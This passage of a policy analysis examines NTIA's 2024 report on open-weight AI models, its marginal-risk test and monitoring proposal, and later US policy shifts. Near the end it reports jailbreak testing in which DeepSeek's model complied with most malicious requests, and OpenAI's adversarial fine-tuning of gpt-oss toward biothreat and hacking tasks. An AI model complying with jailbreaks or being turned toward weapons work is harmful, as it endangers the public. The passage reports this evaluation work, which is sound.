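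The weakest part of the filing is the business case for following voluntary guidelines. IST cited a finding by the consultancy Bain that companies with an effective approach to responsible AI doubled their profit impact from AI compared with companies without one. Well-managed companies may be better at both responsible AI and making money from AI, so the comparison does not show that the safeguards caused the profits. IST suggested that this material might not belong in a technical publication.

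By March 2025, when the McGovern Foundation renewed its funding, IST was calling the work "AI risk reduction" and no longer a study of access. Its current projects include an AI Risk Reduction Initiative, a survey of what national security professionals expect from AI, and work on export controls for AI chips. IST also has an SL5 Task Force on AI security, named after the highest level on a RAND scale for protecting model weights from theft.

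## NTIA's July 2024 report and US policy since

NTIA told the President in the executive summary of its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report*, dated 30 July 2024, that the evidence justified neither restricting open weights nor permanently ruling out restrictions. It wanted the government to watch for particular risks and prepare to act on them.

### What counted as a marginal risk

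In NTIA's *Background*, the chapter on method, the agency set three conditions that a risk or benefit had to meet to count as marginal:

1. Its size differs between dual-use foundation models with public weights and those without.
2. It is greater for dual-use foundation models than for other technologies, such as search engines, and for AI models outside the legal definition, such as those with fewer than 10 billion parameters.
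3. It comes from future open-weight models, over and above those that people can already download.

The third condition matters most for policies that restrict weights, since nobody can recall a model that is already public. The condition is a sensible guide to what a restriction could achieve, but the baseline rises with every release. If each new open model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, no single release adds much risk, even though ten in a row might. NTIA warned that, even under its test, distributing an unsafe open model was not wise just because equally unsafe systems existed, but it did not explain how officials should reconcile that warning with the test.

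The second condition, the minimum size, causes a more immediate problem. NTIA's clearest evidence of harm concerned the use of open image models to make sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented. It found that this use increased marginal risk over both closed models and existing technology. Yet one of the main models involved, Stable Diffusion 1.5, has 860 million parameters, less than a tenth of the minimum, so the best-documented marginal risk in the report fell outside NTIA's own definition of the term. NTIA acknowledged that its discussion of social harms extrapolated from models below the size limit. That was better than leaving those harms out, but a restriction based on the legal definition would not have covered these models.

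### What NTIA found in each area

NTIA stated that no current model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than information already on the internet. In an endnote, it named Google DeepMind's protein-structure model AlphaFold as a possible counterexample. NTIA expected the risk to grow if developers trained models on confidential or specially selected data, or if models became much better at multi-step reasoning. It added that information may not be the main obstacle, because someone with a design still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill.

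The evidence on cyberattacks was also unclear. NTIA thought the largest near-term effect might be on phishing and other ways of tricking people, rather than on finding new software flaws. Defenders benefit too, since a company can adapt an open model to detect threats without sending sensitive data to anyone else.

NTIA worried that rival countries could use American open models for military and intelligence work, and so avoid US controls on advanced chips. It noted that many American open models were better than most closed models developed abroad. This lead was also an argument for openness, because other countries might build on American models instead of a competitor's. Both arguments depended on the United States staying ahead in open models.

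NTIA observed that the state-linked hackers in OpenAI's account had chosen closed models although open ones were available. This is compatible with OpenAI's point about shutting attackers out, since attackers use whatever works best, and in 2024 that was usually a closed model.

Political deepfakes and disinformation seemed less dependent on open weights. The fake recording of Biden that discouraged people from voting in New Hampshire's January 2024 primary was made with a proprietary voice-cloning model. Some researchers also argued that the hard part of a disinformation campaign is reaching an audience, and that cheaper content does little to help with that.

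NTIA expected open weights to help businesses that build products on AI models, but to have little effect on competition among the companies that train the largest ones. It compared the $2.6 billion requested over six years for a national AI research resource with the more than $7 billion that Meta expected to spend on graphics processors in 2024 alone. Public weights could give a false impression of competition if a few companies still controlled the computing power.

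NTIA concluded that models were changing too fast for anyone to tell whether the marginal risks of open weights outweighed the benefits, either overall or within a single area. This is a weaker conclusion than supporters of open models sometimes draw from the report, since NTIA did not find open weights safe. Most of its evidence also came from models that were already public, so it is of little use for judging future ones.

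### Three options

NTIA considered restricting open weights, monitoring them, and accepting or promoting them.

Restrictions could include a ban on publishing certain weights, export controls, mandatory government approval, or staged release, in which a developer widens access gradually. These measures might keep dangerous models from terrorists and hostile states, but they would also slow safety research and might push talent and investment abroad. If other countries kept publishing comparable models, the danger would remain whatever the United States did.

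The government could promote openness by leaving developers alone or by helping them through subsidies and government purchasing. This approach would burden business and research the least, but NTIA objected that it would leave the government less able to understand new risks or respond to them.

NTIA chose monitoring, which keeps the benefits of open models while officials gather evidence and expertise. The main drawbacks of monitoring are the cost to the government and the burden of disclosure on companies, especially small ones. NTIA admitted that a badly run programme could spend public money without reducing the risk much, and that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them.

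### How the monitoring would work

NTIA's first recommended step was to collect evidence. It wanted the government to standardise tests and audits, do its own research and fund outside researchers. It also wanted the government to require audits, where the law allowed, of certain closed models, particularly those more capable than the best open ones, because closed models are the best available indication of what open models will soon be able to do. For each risk, officials would keep a file with one or more indicators, a threshold for each indicator, and a set of possible responses.

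In the second step, officials would evaluate the evidence, including the lag between closed and open models, which NTIA called the "policymaking runway". They would also need better ways to decide which models to watch. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, fell outside the legal definition but beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several benchmarks. NTIA listed ten factors, including training data, computing power, the number of people using a model, and its performance on particular tasks.

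The third step was to act once a risk crossed its threshold and the marginal risks came to "substantially outweigh" the marginal benefit. The government could then stop a developer from publishing weights while still allowing public access through an API, or in the extreme case block both. NTIA thought such restrictions should require significant evidence. It often preferred other measures, such as controls on physical materials, better email filters, or help for victims, and expected that in many cases the most effective measures would not involve the weights.

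An appendix works through an example in which AI makes it easier for a lone domestic attacker to build a weapon. Its two indicators are how much training a person needs to build the weapon with a model's help and how hard the materials are to get. In the table below, "weights" means restricting open weights and access to closed models for specific classes of model. "Materials" means restricting particular materials, and "fine-tuning" means security controls on fine-tuning closed models through an API with, for example, biological or chemical data.

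| Source of materials | Average adult | Hobbyist or specialised bachelor's degree | Specialised master's degree | Specialised doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Weights or materials | Materials |
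| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Weights or materials | Do nothing |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Weights | Weights | Do nothing | Do nothing |

NTIA offered the grid to show how a decision might work and left the actual thresholds to specialists, but the grid is still the most concrete part of the report. Restricting weights is an option in 11 of the 16 cells. It is the only option in two, where the law already regulates the materials heavily and AI could guide an amateur. NTIA presumably reasoned that the government has little left to tighten in those cases except the model. But heavy regulation would still hinder an amateur, so it isn't obvious that restricting weights would do the most good in these two cells.

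The grid also leaves out the comparison at the centre of NTIA's method. It covers whom AI enables, but not how much of that help comes from open weights in particular. It has no place for benefits either, though NTIA wanted officials to weigh them when setting thresholds.

Timing is the programme's greatest weakness. NTIA conceded that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after developers had built or released a model with the dangerous ability. Officials have time to respond if a closed model shows the ability before open models catch up, but they have none if an open model shows it first.

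### IST's place in the report

NTIA cited IST's December 2023 report in its request for comment but did not cite IST in the final report or its 286 endnotes. It credited Solaiman, a group at Stanford and several filers for the idea that openness is a gradient. It cited Kapoor and colleagues in more than a dozen endnotes and quoted their definition of marginal risk.

IST may have influenced NTIA without being cited. NTIA's staff had read IST's report, or at least knew of it, and government documents often use ideas without naming their authors. But Solaiman's earlier paper or the other filings could explain any sign of that influence equally well. Kapoor and colleagues probably mattered more because they offered a way to test what changes when weights are made public, which was the question Biden had asked. IST's matrix had no baseline for measuring that change.

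The two organisations still addressed many of the same issues. The table compares IST's ratings for models that anyone can download without conditions (Level 5) with NTIA's view of similar risks.

| Risk in IST's matrix | IST's rating at Level 5 | NTIA's view |
|---|---|---|
| Race to the bottom | High | Possible, if open weights let some developers ignore safety practices |
| Malicious use | Medium-high | Clear for abusive images, uncertain for weapons and cyberattacks |
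| Capability overhang | Medium-high | Unforeseen abilities are one factor to monitor |
| Compliance failure | Medium-high | Licence terms can be hard to enforce, and developers cannot withdraw access |
| Human out of the loop | Medium-high | Too early for meaningful discussion |
| Reinforcing bias | Medium | More research needed |

IST and NTIA differed most over AI acting without human oversight. In an endnote, NTIA said that open models raise special concerns because users can remove safeguards and give a model more permissions than its developer intended. It declined to go further because the AI agents of the time could not reliably do complex tasks on their own. NTIA's caution was reasonable in 2024, but it depended on a technical limit that developers were working hard to remove. IST's rating was an expert estimate with less evidence behind it, but it kept attention on the risk.

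NTIA's treatment of malicious use was more useful than IST's single rating, because it separated the threats and its grid linked a level of danger to possible actions. However, NTIA completed a grid for only one scenario, while IST rated six kinds of risk. An official who wanted a full monitoring programme would have had to write most of it.

### From monitoring to promotion

NTIA could not carry out the programme itself. When the consultation opened, FedScoop reported that senior officials acknowledged the agency had no specific regulatory authority over these models and would not say which agencies might have it. The July report set no budget or timetable for monitoring, and NTIA did not examine in detail which laws would allow the government to restrict model weights.

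The Commerce Department followed NTIA's main conclusion in January 2025, in the last days of Biden's presidency. Its Bureau of Industry and Security issued an export rule that covered the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted published weights, because it judged that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being. In May 2025 the department, under new leadership, announced that it would rescind the rule.

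President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. This removed the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model and its requirement that developers of certain powerful models report safety-test results to the government. NTIA had named that requirement as an example of the evidence-gathering it wanted. The White House had now abandoned the policy under which NTIA gave its advice, though revoking the order did not refute any of NTIA's findings.

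The White House set out the replacement policy in *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. In NTIA's terms, this moved the government from monitoring open models to promoting them. The plan lets developers choose between open and closed release, and directs the government to create a supportive environment for open models. It gives NTIA the new task of helping small and medium-sized businesses adopt them. Several of the plan's arguments are ones NTIA had listed a year earlier: start-ups need not depend on one supplier, organisations can keep sensitive data to themselves, and American models might become the world's standard.

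The plan also called for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, to lead evaluations of advanced AI for national security risks. In September 2025 the Center published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases its weights. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

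This was the kind of testing NTIA had recommended, but it did not measure the marginal risk of open weights. It compared the safeguards that developers had shipped, which anyone with the weights can remove. The Center also did not set a threshold at which the government would act.

Policymakers also seemed to have less time to prepare for new capabilities in open-weight models. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that these models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average, a third of the time Biden had allowed for the consultation and report.

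OpenAI came closer to measuring marginal risk in August 2025, when it released its open-weight model gpt-oss. Before the release, its researchers fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as they could make it, as a well-resourced attacker might. They trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats, for which it could browse the web, and on hacking challenges. They described the work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

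The modified model performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its "high" risk level in both fields. It might have added slightly to the biological capabilities of other open-weight models but did not substantially advance them. OpenAI was judging its own product, and its tests could not show whether a real attacker would succeed in a laboratory. But the researchers tested what users could turn the model into before anyone outside the company could download it. This addresses NTIA's complaint that evidence usually comes too late. The comparison with existing open models also meets NTIA's third condition, and it has the same limitation, because a small increase over a rising baseline can be a large one over the baseline of a few years before.
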